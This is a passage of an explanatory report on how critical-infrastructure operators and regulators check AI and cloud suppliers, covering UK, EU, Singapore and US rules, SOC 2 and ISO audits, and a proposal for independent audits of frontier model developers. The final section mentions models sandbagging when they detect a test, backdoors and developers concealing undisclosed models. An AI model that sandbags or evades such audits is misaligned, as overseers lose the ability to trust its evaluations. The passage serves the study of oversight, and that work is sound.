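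The Bill would regulate data centres with a computing load of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. It would also regulate medium and large managed service providers, which run or maintain other organisations' computer systems. Regulators could designate a critical supplier in any line of business if a failure in its systems could disrupt an essential service and cause significant harm to the economy or society. As introduced, the Bill limited this power to companies that directly supply an operator or a regulated digital or managed service provider. The firm that sells the alarm assistant to the electricity company could qualify, but the developer of the underlying model would be harder to designate unless it also supplied the cloud provider.

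Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes planned rules that would require regulated organisations to send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre would receive both. Some incidents would qualify even if they had not interrupted a service. Data centres, managed service providers and digital service providers would also have to identify customers likely to have suffered harm and keep them informed. For the most serious ordinary breaches, the Bill as introduced sets a maximum fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

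The government added further powers while the Bill was in the Lords. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in August on a possible ban on buying from risky vendors. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) described the amendments as giving ministers new powers to restrict risky technology providers. The *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (UK Parliament, 2026) refers to directions in cases "involving a risk to national security interests". Such a decision could be based on who owns or influences a supplier, which testing its product would not reveal. Operators would then need a replacement even if the original worked well, like the contractors caught up in the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic.

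An amendment of 19 October would help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details are left to later regulations and a consultation with industry. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical commentary, argues that the amendment would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If ministers used it that way, British officials could examine a model's behaviour themselves. The government's emphasis on cybersecurity incidents suggests a narrower use, but much will depend on the regulations.

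The Bill is not yet law. Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026 and held a vote on a motion to reject Lords Amendment 108. Business Quarter reports that the Lords will consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), some provisions will start on the day the Bill becomes law or two months later, but the main duties, on risk management and incident notification, need further regulations. The compliance site ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) expects these to take effect around 2028.

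### The EU's NIS2 directive

NIS2, the EU's second directive on network and information security, already covers much of what the British Bill proposes. It applies to medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health, water and digital infrastructure. It binds cloud providers, data centres and managed service providers directly, along with the operators that use them. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, but Mayer Brown noted in November 2025 that some had still not done so.

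NIS2 requires an operator to manage the security of its supply chain. The operator must consider each direct supplier's weaknesses, the quality of its products and how securely it develops them. Because this duty refers to direct suppliers, a hospital that buys diagnostic software must assess the software company, but is not expressly required to assess the company that trained the model inside. The hospital could still ask the software company how it checks its own suppliers.

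Organisations must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. EU rules from 2024 define which incidents are significant for cloud providers. One threshold is a complete outage of more than 30 minutes, and others cover reduced availability and suspected deliberate compromise of data. None of the thresholds covers a decline in the quality of a model's answers.

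Under NIS2, authorities can inspect the most important organisations, called "essential entities", and subject them to regular security audits by an independent body, which can amount to third-party assurance. Essential entities face maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers make NIS2 the closest equivalent to DORA for European energy, water and health. But nobody under NIS2 compiles the contracts of all the electricity companies to find out which suppliers they share, although EU bodies can jointly assess the risks of particular supply chains.

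### Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill

Singapore's Parliament passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill in October 2026. The government had been preparing it since October 2023, when a data centre's cooling system failed and interrupted services at two banks, DBS and Citibank. About 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions failed. The existing Cybersecurity Act was little help because the outage was not caused by an attack.

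When ministers announced the planned law in 2024, they said it would cover dangers beyond cyberattacks, such as badly configured systems, fires, water leaks and cooling failures. They expected to require major cloud providers and data-centre operators to meet minimum standards and report incidents. Voluntary guidelines followed in February 2025, with measures for separating customers from one another, controlling access and recovering from failures.

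The planned rules apply to the infrastructure, so they can protect a hospital and a bank that use the same data centre, even if neither has the bargaining power to demand better cooling. The approach is weaker for AI, because a model can give a nurse the wrong dose even if the data centre it runs in is well cooled.

Singapore also relies on contracts. Since its 2024 amendments, the Cybersecurity Act has allowed operators of essential services to use critical systems that a supplier owns. The operator remains responsible for those systems and must obtain legally binding cybersecurity commitments from the supplier.

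### What the EU AI Act asks of suppliers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets requirements for how certain AI systems behave. It classifies a system as high-risk if the system is a safety component in the management or operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's examples include a system that monitors water pressure and one that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Components used only for cybersecurity do not count as safety components.

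Suppose the electricity company with the alarm assistant is in the EU. If the assistant gives a low rank to the alarm for a live cable in the street, staff may cut the power too late, so the assistant is arguably a safety component. The software firm might answer that it only sorts information for the people who make the decisions. The Act exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory work and pose no significant risk. The firm decides for itself whether its system is exempt and must document its reasoning, but a regulator can later disagree.

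If the assistant is high-risk, the software firm is its "provider" under the Act. The firm must manage risks throughout the assistant's life, examine the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, design the assistant so people can oversee it, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also state the expected accuracy in the instructions and collect evidence of performance after the sale. The electricity company must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the assistant and report serious problems.

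The software firm needs help from its own suppliers to do all this. The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies the AI, tools, services or components in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and assistance that the provider needs to comply. Of the Act's provisions, this one addresses the accountability horizon most directly, because it gives the software firm a legal basis for questioning the model developer and the cloud provider. But suppliers may protect trade secrets, and the electricity company is not a party to the agreement. Free open-source tools are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. The open-source edition of LiteLLM, the library that attackers corrupted in March 2026, would therefore be exempt.

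Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models documentation of what a model can and cannot do, how to integrate it, and where its training data came from. The Act places further duties on developers of the most capable models, as do laws in California and New York.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. An electricity company signing a three-year contract now will therefore need its supplier to be ready to comply before the contract ends.

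Even then, no outsider has to examine the assistant before it goes on sale. For critical infrastructure, the software firm carries out the conformity assessment itself and declares that its system meets the requirements. The evidence the Act requires about the system's behaviour therefore comes from the firm, though regulators can demand the documents and test the system later.

### The voluntary approach in the United States

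The United States has no general law on AI suppliers to critical infrastructure. A 1962 law lets federal banking agencies examine companies that perform certain services for banks, but the country has no public list of critical providers like those in Europe. Outside finance, federal advice comes mainly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes standards and guidance but does not enforce them.

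In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile would apply NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, to that setting. The framework treats validity and reliability as conditions of trustworthy AI, alongside safety, security and other properties, so the profile could cover how AI systems behave as well as their cybersecurity. The profile is meant to guide operators towards suitable practices when they adopt AI.

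NIST's Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, adapts the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI to defend networks, and resisting attacks that use AI. The framework already advises organisations to write security requirements into supplier contracts, and the profile extends this advice to models and data. An operator can make either profile binding on a supplier by including it in their contract. A large operator may be able to negotiate this, but a rural water utility will probably have to accept the supplier's terms.

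The power grid is an exception. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the high-voltage network, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes them binding in the United States. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. NERC's supply chain standard, CIP-013, requires power companies to have a plan for assessing the risks of vendors' products when buying important control systems. The plan must cover how vendors will report incidents and disclose known vulnerabilities, how the company will control vendors' remote access, and how it will verify that software and updates are genuine and unaltered.

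CIP-013 binds power companies but not their vendors. It does not cover whether a company obtained the contract terms it asked for or whether the vendor keeps to them. An auditor can therefore find that a company followed its plan even if a vendor refused every request. In 2024 FERC proposed requiring companies to check whether the information they receive from vendors is complete and accurate. In September 2025 it ordered NERC to strengthen the rules on identifying and responding to supplier risks.

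The standard might not apply to the alarm assistant. Local distribution networks mostly fall outside NERC's authority. On the high-voltage network, the strictest rules cover equipment whose failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. A company could argue that the assistant falls outside those rules because staff can read the alarms without it, although this argument weakens as staff come to rely on it. Where the rules do apply, the requirement to verify software is of little use for a model that stays in the cloud, because it suits programs that the company installs on its own machines.

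### How much of this covers behaviour?

The faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 are a useful test of these rules. The service kept running, and the cause was not an attack. DORA's overseers could not have examined Anthropic because they had not designated it, and a bank would have had to report the problem only if it had noticed it and the effects had been serious enough. The faults would probably not have met the NIS2 thresholds for cloud incidents either. The grid standard would not have covered them, and the NIST profiles are not binding.

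The AI Act could have made a difference if its high-risk rules had been in force and someone had built Claude into a safety component. The company selling it would have had to monitor the component's accuracy and act on a decline, though it could have missed the fault, as Anthropic's own evaluations did.

Most of the rules therefore concentrate on resilience and security. Financial regulators address the behaviour of AI models mainly by regulating the suppliers' customers. Breeden points to the Bank's 2023 principles on model risk, which include factors relevant to AI but apply to banks rather than their suppliers. Many firms struggle to apply their model risk rules to vendors' models. In the table, "genuineness" means that a component is what its supplier says it is.

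| Rules | Who is bound | Evidence due | Claims addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU finance) | Financial firms; 19 providers designated in November 2025 | Contract registers, incident reports and penetration tests from firms; documents and access for inspectors from providers | Availability, security |
| Critical third parties regime (UK finance) | Nine designated suppliers | Maps of dependencies, scenario tests, incident reports, yearly self-assessments | Availability, security |
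| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK, not yet law) | Operators; cloud and managed service providers; data centres; designated suppliers | Incident reports; proof of security measures, with details to follow | Availability, security; behaviour only if the AI clause leads to wider testing |
| NIS2 (EU) | Operators in 18 sectors; cloud providers, data centres and managed service providers | Incident reports, records of security measures, audits on demand | Availability, security |
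| Digital Infrastructure Bill (Singapore, passed October 2026) | Major cloud providers and data centres, under the 2024 plan | Incident reports and compliance with minimum standards, under the same plan | Availability, security |
| AI Act (EU) | Providers and users of high-risk systems, their suppliers, and developers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation, accuracy figures, the provider's own conformity assessment, information from suppliers | Behaviour, security, part of genuineness |
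| NIST profiles (US) | Nobody, unless a contract adopts them | Whatever the contract specifies | Security; behaviour in the planned infrastructure profile |
| CIP-013 (US power grid) | Owners and operators of important high-voltage systems | A supply-chain plan and records of following it | Security, genuineness of software |

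## What does an audit report or certificate prove about a cloud provider?

Few operators inspect a cloud provider themselves. Most ask for a SOC 2 report or a certificate under an international standard, and file it as proof that they checked the provider. These documents can be genuine third-party assurance, but each supports a narrower claim than its logo on a provider's website suggests. LiteLLM was advertising both a SOC 2 report and a certificate of this kind when attackers corrupted its software in March 2026.

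### How accountants produce a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report covers a supplier's controls, meaning the procedures and technical measures that keep its service secure and working. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) designed SOC 2 for companies that outsource work to a supplier. According to AICPA's *System and Organization Controls*, such reports give users information they need to assess the risks of outsourcing. Only a licensed accounting firm can issue a SOC 2 report.

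The supplier's management first writes a description of its system. Management is ultimately responsible for the content, according to the accounting firm Linford & Co, and the AICPA's criteria for the description require judgement about what to include. Management also chooses which categories the audit covers. Security is compulsory, while availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity are optional. Processing integrity covers whether a system handles data completely, accurately and on time, so it is the closest category to whether the alarm assistant ranks alarms properly. Even then, the auditor measures accuracy against what the supplier promised, and the software firm may have promised very little.

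The auditor compares the supplier's controls with the criteria for each category. One criterion is that only authorised people can get into the system, but the supplier decides how to achieve this. The AICPA publishes "points of focus" that suggest what to consider under each criterion. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* notes that a supplier need not have a control for every point, as long as its controls materially meet the criterion. Two suppliers with equally clean reports can therefore protect their customers quite differently.

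In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Suppose the software firm requires two engineers to approve every change to the assistant. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the rule exists and makes sense, and for a Type 2 report also picks some of the changes made during the period and looks for both approvals.

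Auditors seldom check every case. If a cloud provider made 4,000 changes in a year and 80 of them (2%) skipped approval, an auditor who examined 25 changes at random, a common sample size, would have about a 60% chance of finding none of the 80 (0.98^25 ≈ 0.60). If 10% had skipped approval, the chance of missing them all would be only 7%. Sampling is good at finding controls that fail often, but it can miss rare failures, and an attacker may need only one bad change.

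A failed test is called an exception. Auditors weigh exceptions by their cause, frequency, severity and effect, according to Open Exam Prep's *17.4 Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls*, a study guide. An auditor can list several exceptions and still give a clean opinion if other controls made up for them. Customers who read only the opinion at the front will miss the list of tests and exceptions at the back.

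The opinion also depends on steps the customer is supposed to take, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains that a supplier must identify these "complementary user entity controls". If the electricity company never reads the list, it may be relying on protection that nobody provides. The company also has to check when the audit period ended. Suppliers often cover the months since then with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but that is a first-party statement.

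### A component that no report covers

A supplier can leave its own suppliers out of the audit. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that under the "carve-out" method, the supplier describes the services it buys and the controls it expects the company providing them to have, but the auditor does not examine those services or controls. Under the "inclusive" method, the auditor tests both companies and the opinion covers both. Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls* describes the inclusive method as "not commonly used".

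Management makes the choice. An AICPA comparison on the US Department of Labor's website (2022) contrasts this with an examination of a company's entire cybersecurity programme, in which management is responsible for every control, even if an outside company performs it. Accountants can therefore close the gap with this second type of examination, but suppliers mostly don't ask for it.

Suppose all three suppliers behind the alarm assistant have clean Type 2 reports with the following scopes.

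| Report | Covers | Leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | The assistant, its filters, staff access to it | Hosting of the model |
| Cloud provider | Data centres and the platform that runs models | Choosing a model and testing its answers |
| Model developer | Its offices, training systems and own online service | Copies of the model that cloud providers run |

Suppose the cloud provider compresses its copy of the model to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed version ranks some alarms too low. The cloud provider's auditor may check that a manager approved the change, but not whether the model's answers are still good, because the provider's report lists that as the customers' responsibility. The software firm's auditor excluded the hosting from its audit, and the model developer's auditor examined a different copy. All three reports can be accurate even though none of the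 auditors has examined the model that ranks the alarms.

The electricity company could find the gap by comparing what each supplier expects of the next with what the next supplier's report covers. But SOC 2 reports are normally confidential. The electricity company is not a customer of the cloud provider or the developer, and the software firm may not be allowed to share their reports.

In November 2026, attackers broke into Fireworks AI, a company that hosts AI models, and obtained chat transcripts from users of one of its customers, the notes and documents program Notion. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the breach affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces and that most of the transcripts could not be traced to anyone. Under a carve-out, an audit of Notion would not have tested Fireworks.

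### What ISO certificates cover

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers an organisation's information security management system, which is its routine for identifying risks, choosing controls, checking whether they work and correcting mistakes. The standard lists 93 controls in an annex, and the organisation must justify including or excluding each one. The certifier returns at least once a year for a smaller check and repeats the full audit every three years. Customers usually get only a short certificate, without the tests and exceptions that a SOC 2 report contains. The certificate may cover only a single product or data centre, so customers should check its scope first.

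ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. An organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, consider how they affect people, and manage its data and suppliers. But the standard sets no minimum accuracy. If the software firm aimed to put the decisive alarm among the top three in 90% of storms and achieved only 85%, it could still release the assistant, record its reasons and plan an improvement. An auditor might find nothing wrong, because the firm followed a reasonable process.

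Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. In August and September that year, faults in its systems made some of Claude's answers worse, and its own evaluations did not detect the decline. The certificate covered how Anthropic manages AI and did not guarantee the quality of Claude's answers, so the faults do not necessarily mean that the certifier made a mistake.

Certifiers have had rules specific to AI only since July 2025, when ISO/IEC 42006 was published. It adds to the general standard for certifiers, which already requires impartiality. The new standard requires certifiers to use auditors who understand both AI and management systems, and to allow enough time for an audit given the organisation's size and what it does with AI. Anthropic and AWS obtained their certificates before it was published. A buyer can ask whether a national accreditation body has since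 checked the certifier against the new standard.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has written a list of controls specifically for AI, called the AI Controls Matrix. It covers 18 domains, from audit to the security of staff laptops, and assigns controls to different roles. A "model provider" develops the model, an "application provider" builds a product on it, and an "orchestrated service provider" runs the platform in between. In the electricity company's case, these are roughly the model developer, the software firm and the part of the cloud provider that hosts the model. If all three used the matrix, the electricity company could see which of them was supposed to look after each component.

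The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) includes one control that requires independent assessments at least once a year and another that calls for assessments based on risk, including after significant changes such as deploying a new model. For platform companies, the alliance prioritizes the security of the systems that serve models, separation between customers, and resilience.

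The guidelines call for assessors who are independent of the teams that develop and operate the system. A cloud provider's internal audit department could arguably meet that description, but its work would still be a first-party check.

The Cloud Security Alliance keeps a public registry called STAR, where companies can publish their assessment results. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about itself. For ordinary cloud security, Level 2 requires an outside audit. When the alliance launched an AI version in October 2025, Level 2 combined an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with the company's own questionnaire, which the alliance scores using AI. An outside auditor has therefore examined the management system, but many of the detailed answers about controls may still be the company's own unaudited claims. An operator that sees "Level 2" needs to check which parts an auditor tested.

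### Microsoft's missing key rotation

In 2023 Microsoft's cloud had SOC 2 reports, ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and authorisation for US government use. That May and June, hackers linked to China read email at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and private experts, published its findings in April 2024.

The hackers had a signing key for consumer accounts that Microsoft had created in 2016. Anyone who holds such a key can produce credentials that other systems accept. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after the procedure led to a major outage. It had no automatic warning for keys that were too old. A separate flaw allowed a consumer key to open business and government mailboxes as well. Microsoft never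 established how the hackers had obtained the key.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, because it had paid for more detailed logs and written its own rule for spotting unusual mailbox access. The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

The intrusion reflects badly on audits, because replacing old keys is a standard security practice and auditors know how to check for it. But one intrusion cannot show that audits are useless, since nobody knows how many others they prevented. The problem may have been outside the audit's scope. An auditor of a business email service tests the controls that management has described for that service, and may never look at the keys for consumer accounts. The hackers got in through the connection between the business and consumer systems.

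### Continuous evidence in the United States

A key can become outdated in the long gap between yearly audits. FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US federal agencies, is introducing a route called 20x that relies less on documents and more on automatic checks. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* requires providers to keep validating a set of Key Security Indicators, and to have assessors regularly examine how well they do this. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* says providers should collect evidence continuously, detect settings that have drifted and raise an alert when something departs from the approved state.

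The evidence has to be machine-readable so agencies can analyse it with their own software. FedRAMP argues that the law calls for automating the assessment itself, not just the old paperwork.

The route is still new. AI services that FedRAMP had prioritised were eligible for the second pilot phase, which received 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP authorised the first group on 6 March 2026 and six more providers by 27 April. In August, Bright Defense's *FedRAMP 20x Accelerates Continuous Validation* reported that a third phase was under way and that FedRAMP expected to open submissions to the public by the end of September.

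An automatic check on the age of signing keys would have flagged Microsoft's key every day for two years. But the provider has to include the right keys in the check, and somebody has to act on the warning. Assessors also have a different job under 20x. They verify the evidence without passing or failing the provider, according to Elevate's *FedRAMP 20X Assessment*, and each agency decides whether to accept the risk. An agency with security specialists can realistically do this, but a small water company that used the same evidence might have nobody who could interpret it.

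### The stalled European scheme

The European Union has been trying since 2019 to create a single cloud certificate. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a draft in December 2020 with three levels of assurance. Governments then disagreed over whether the highest level should be limited to providers not subject to foreign law, which would have excluded the big American companies. France wanted such a rule and has one in its national scheme, SecNumCloud. A 2024 draft of the EU scheme dropped the rule, but the European Commission had not adopted the scheme by January 2026, when it proposed an overhaul of the law behind EU cybersecurity certificates.

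The disagreement is partly about what a security certificate should cover. A data centre can have excellent technical controls, but a foreign court may still be able to order its owner to hand over data. Testing those controls will not resolve that problem. In the meantime, European operators have to choose among national schemes, ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports.

### The accusations against Delve

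These documents are worth something only if somebody did the checks. Delve had automated compliance work for LiteLLM and many other companies. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claims to work for a former Delve customer accused the company of faking the checks. DeepDelver (2026) alleges that Delve gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that had never happened, and wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance, which the audit firms then signed without real checks. Delve also allegedly offered a public page listing the customer's security measures before the customer had done any of the work.

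Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* repeats that outside auditors issue the reports, describes the minutes as templates for customers to edit, and attributes the resemblance between reports to shared standards. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, the chief executive, Kaushik, blamed a cyberattack and a smear campaign. He also acknowledged that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company said it was removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free new audits and halting any automation that touched the auditors' work.

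The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. The newspaper also noted that some of Delve's customers process Americans' health data. The evidence shows that Delve, which claims more than 1,700 customers, thought its arrangements with auditors needed substantial changes, but it doesn't show that any particular report was false.

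A company with a doubtful audit report may still be secure. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) says that the company's controls existed independently of Delve, and that the question was whether anyone had verified them properly. A breach doesn't prove that an audit was fake, either. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* linked a second Delve customer, Context AI, to a break-in at the cloud company Vercel, which hackers entered through Context AI's app. But companies with thorough audits, such as Microsoft, have also been hacked.

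IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on certifications may bear the liability if those certifications turn out to be flawed. So a hospital could have to explain itself to its regulator even if it accepted a flawed certification in good faith.

The accounting profession has begun to look for the problem more actively. In May 2026 the AICPA alerted its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other audit firms' work, to SOC 2 engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* does not mention Delve, but explains that audits that ignore a client's particular risks violate professional standards. Shared templates can explain similar wording, but they are a weak justification for giving two different companies the same risk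 assessment.

If reviewers suspect that an audit firm is copying its reports, they may compare several of them, often about five. This is a sensible test because a copied report can look fine on its own. However, AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) requires a review only once every three years, so a careless firm could issue many reports before anyone compares them. A buyer can ask for the audit firm's latest peer review and check whether the system description in the audit report matches the product it bought.

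The AICPA has proposed updates to the SOC 2 criteria, with comments due by mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy. KPMG expects the changes to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

### Do certified firms have fewer breaches?

There is surprisingly little good evidence on whether certification reduces breaches. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without a certificate, but nearly every large cloud provider has several. Careful companies may also be the most likely to seek certification, in which case certified companies would have had fewer breaches anyway.

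The best evidence is a 2018 study of American hospitals by Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson. It compared hospitals that had attested to meeting federal standards for electronic health records, which included security requirements, with similar hospitals that had not. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but the improvement did not continue the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later. Because the hospitals attested to their own compliance, the study measures the effect of having to meet a standard more than the effect of an outside audit.

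Certifiers and governments report much better results. HITRUST, which certifies security mainly in American health care, said 0.59% of its certified systems had reported a breach in 2024. The British government says organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer insurance claims. Both figures are encouraging, particularly because Cyber Essentials concentrates on a few specific measures such as prompt updates. But HITRUST's figure has no comparison group, and neither figure separates the effect of certification from the habits of the organisations that choose it.

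Certification can also attract less trustworthy suppliers. Benjamin Edelman found in the 2000s that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and the seal was easy to get. His result is old and concerns consumer websites, so it can't be applied directly to cloud providers, but it suggests that a certificate's value depends on how hard it is for a bad supplier to obtain.

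### One audit for thousands of customers

The practical case for standard reports is still strong. Suppose a cloud provider has 5,000 business customers and each sends one inspector for ten days a year. That is 50,000 days of inspection, or full-time work for about 200 people, who would mostly ask the same questions. Giving thousands of visitors access to sensitive systems would itself be a security risk, and small operators could not afford to send anyone. A single good audit costs far less and can go deeper than any one customer could.

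If a shared auditor misses something, every customer misses it. European banking regulators tried to balance this risk against the benefits of sharing in their 2019 guidelines on outsourcing. Banks may pool their audits and use certificates and other outside reports, but for critical functions they should not rely solely on those reports over time. A bank also has to check that a report covers the systems it depends on, and keep the right to carry out its own audit.

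The electricity company could do much the same. It gains little by inspecting door locks at the cloud provider that a competent auditor has already checked. Its engineers would be more useful testing the copy of the model that none of the three reports covers.

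## What would an independent examination of a model developer involve?

A model developer's SOC 2 report covers how the company protects and runs its computers. It doesn't cover what the developer's models can do, how they behave, or whether the company follows its own safety rules before releasing them. The electricity company cannot investigate this itself, because it has no contract with the developer and no right to see the developer's records. An outside examiner could do this for every customer if the developer agreed.

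*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for independently examining model developers. It focuses on "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best available, and on models whose weights the developer keeps private. Several of its authors work at organisations that examine models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so their employers would gain work if developers adopted the plan.

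### What the auditors would examine

The auditors would check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true. They would also compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The plan covers four kinds of risk:

- People may misuse a model, for example to break into computer networks.
- A model may cause harm that nobody intended, such as permanently deleting important files.
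- Outsiders or staff may steal models and data, or tamper with them.
- People may come to harm through using a model, for instance by becoming emotionally dependent on it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. A developer usually runs many versions of its models, so auditors might approve the best-known one while the software firm behind the alarm assistant uses a smaller, cheaper one. The developer might relax a filter the week after the audit. A model that is harmless in a chat window might do damage once the software firm connects it to other programs. The developer might also protect its public service well but leave the weights on a poorly guarded research server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards.

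The auditors would look at the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and governance. Governance includes who approves a release, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff cut corners.

### Four levels of assurance

The plan grades audits by how much confidence they justify. The costs below are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | Example of a conclusion | What they could still miss |
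|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Outputs of several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several teams | The developer's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
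| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All weights, training data and relevant staff | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Corrupted monitoring equipment; tampered chips |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections by several teams | The developer kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

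At level 1 the auditors largely take the developer's word for anything they cannot test. At level 2 they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and check that the model they examined is the one customers receive. Level 4 is based partly on the verification of arms control treaties and is meant to satisfy someone who expects the developer to cheat, such as a rival government.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon.

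Developers have since moved in this direction. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The pilot's rules provide for secure workspace on OpenAI's premises, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These arrangements resemble level 2 more than level 1, though the level an assessor reaches depends on what the company lets it see.

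The faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 show why the level matters to a customer. A level 1 audit completed that July could have been accurate and still given no warning. The continuous monitoring at level 3 might have caught the decline if it sampled the affected servers.

### What each kind of access can support

An auditor who can only send requests and read the answers can prove that a model does something, but not that it never does. If a model gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 requests, an auditor who sends 5,000 will probably see none of it. A model might also perform badly on purpose when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Access to outputs therefore supports claims about how a particular version performed on particular tests.

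Internal records are evidence of what a developer did. If a developer ran a test in five ways and published only the best score, an auditor who repeated the published version would get the same score and suspect nothing. The test logs would show the other four versions. Minutes and release checklists can show whether managers overruled a safety team. But the developer wrote these records and may have left things out.

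An auditor with access to the weights can retrain a copy of the model to remove its refusals and find out the worst it could do if the safeguards failed. They can also look inside the model for signs of sandbagging or a backdoor. Staff can describe things nobody wrote down, such as pressure to finish a safety test before a launch date. With access to both the weights and staff, an auditor can make much stronger claims about the model's limits and how the company really works, but cannot guarantee that the model will behave well, because nobody can yet work out from a model's weights what it will do in every situation.

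Even with all this access, an auditor may not know whether the developer has another, undisclosed model. One way to check is to account for the developer's computing power. A developer with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If trustworthy records account for 7 million of them, any hidden work used at most 200,000. That is too little to train a leading model from scratch, but it could be enough to adapt an existing one. The method also fails if the developer has chips that the auditor doesn't know about, so the plan adds rewards for employees who report undisclosed computing.

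### The rules on independence

Under the plan proposed by Brundage and colleagues, a developer's internal audit department does not count as independent. Lead auditors may not directly own shares in the company they examine, and everyone else on the team must disclose theirs. Audit firms should avoid depending on a single client for much of their income. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues say it may have to be higher for AI because there are so few frontier developers. Firms should also keep audits separate from consulting. People who move between developers and auditors should wait before working on audits that involve their former employer.

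The auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor still has a reason to please a developer who might hire it again, so from level 3 upward someone other than the developer must pay the fee.

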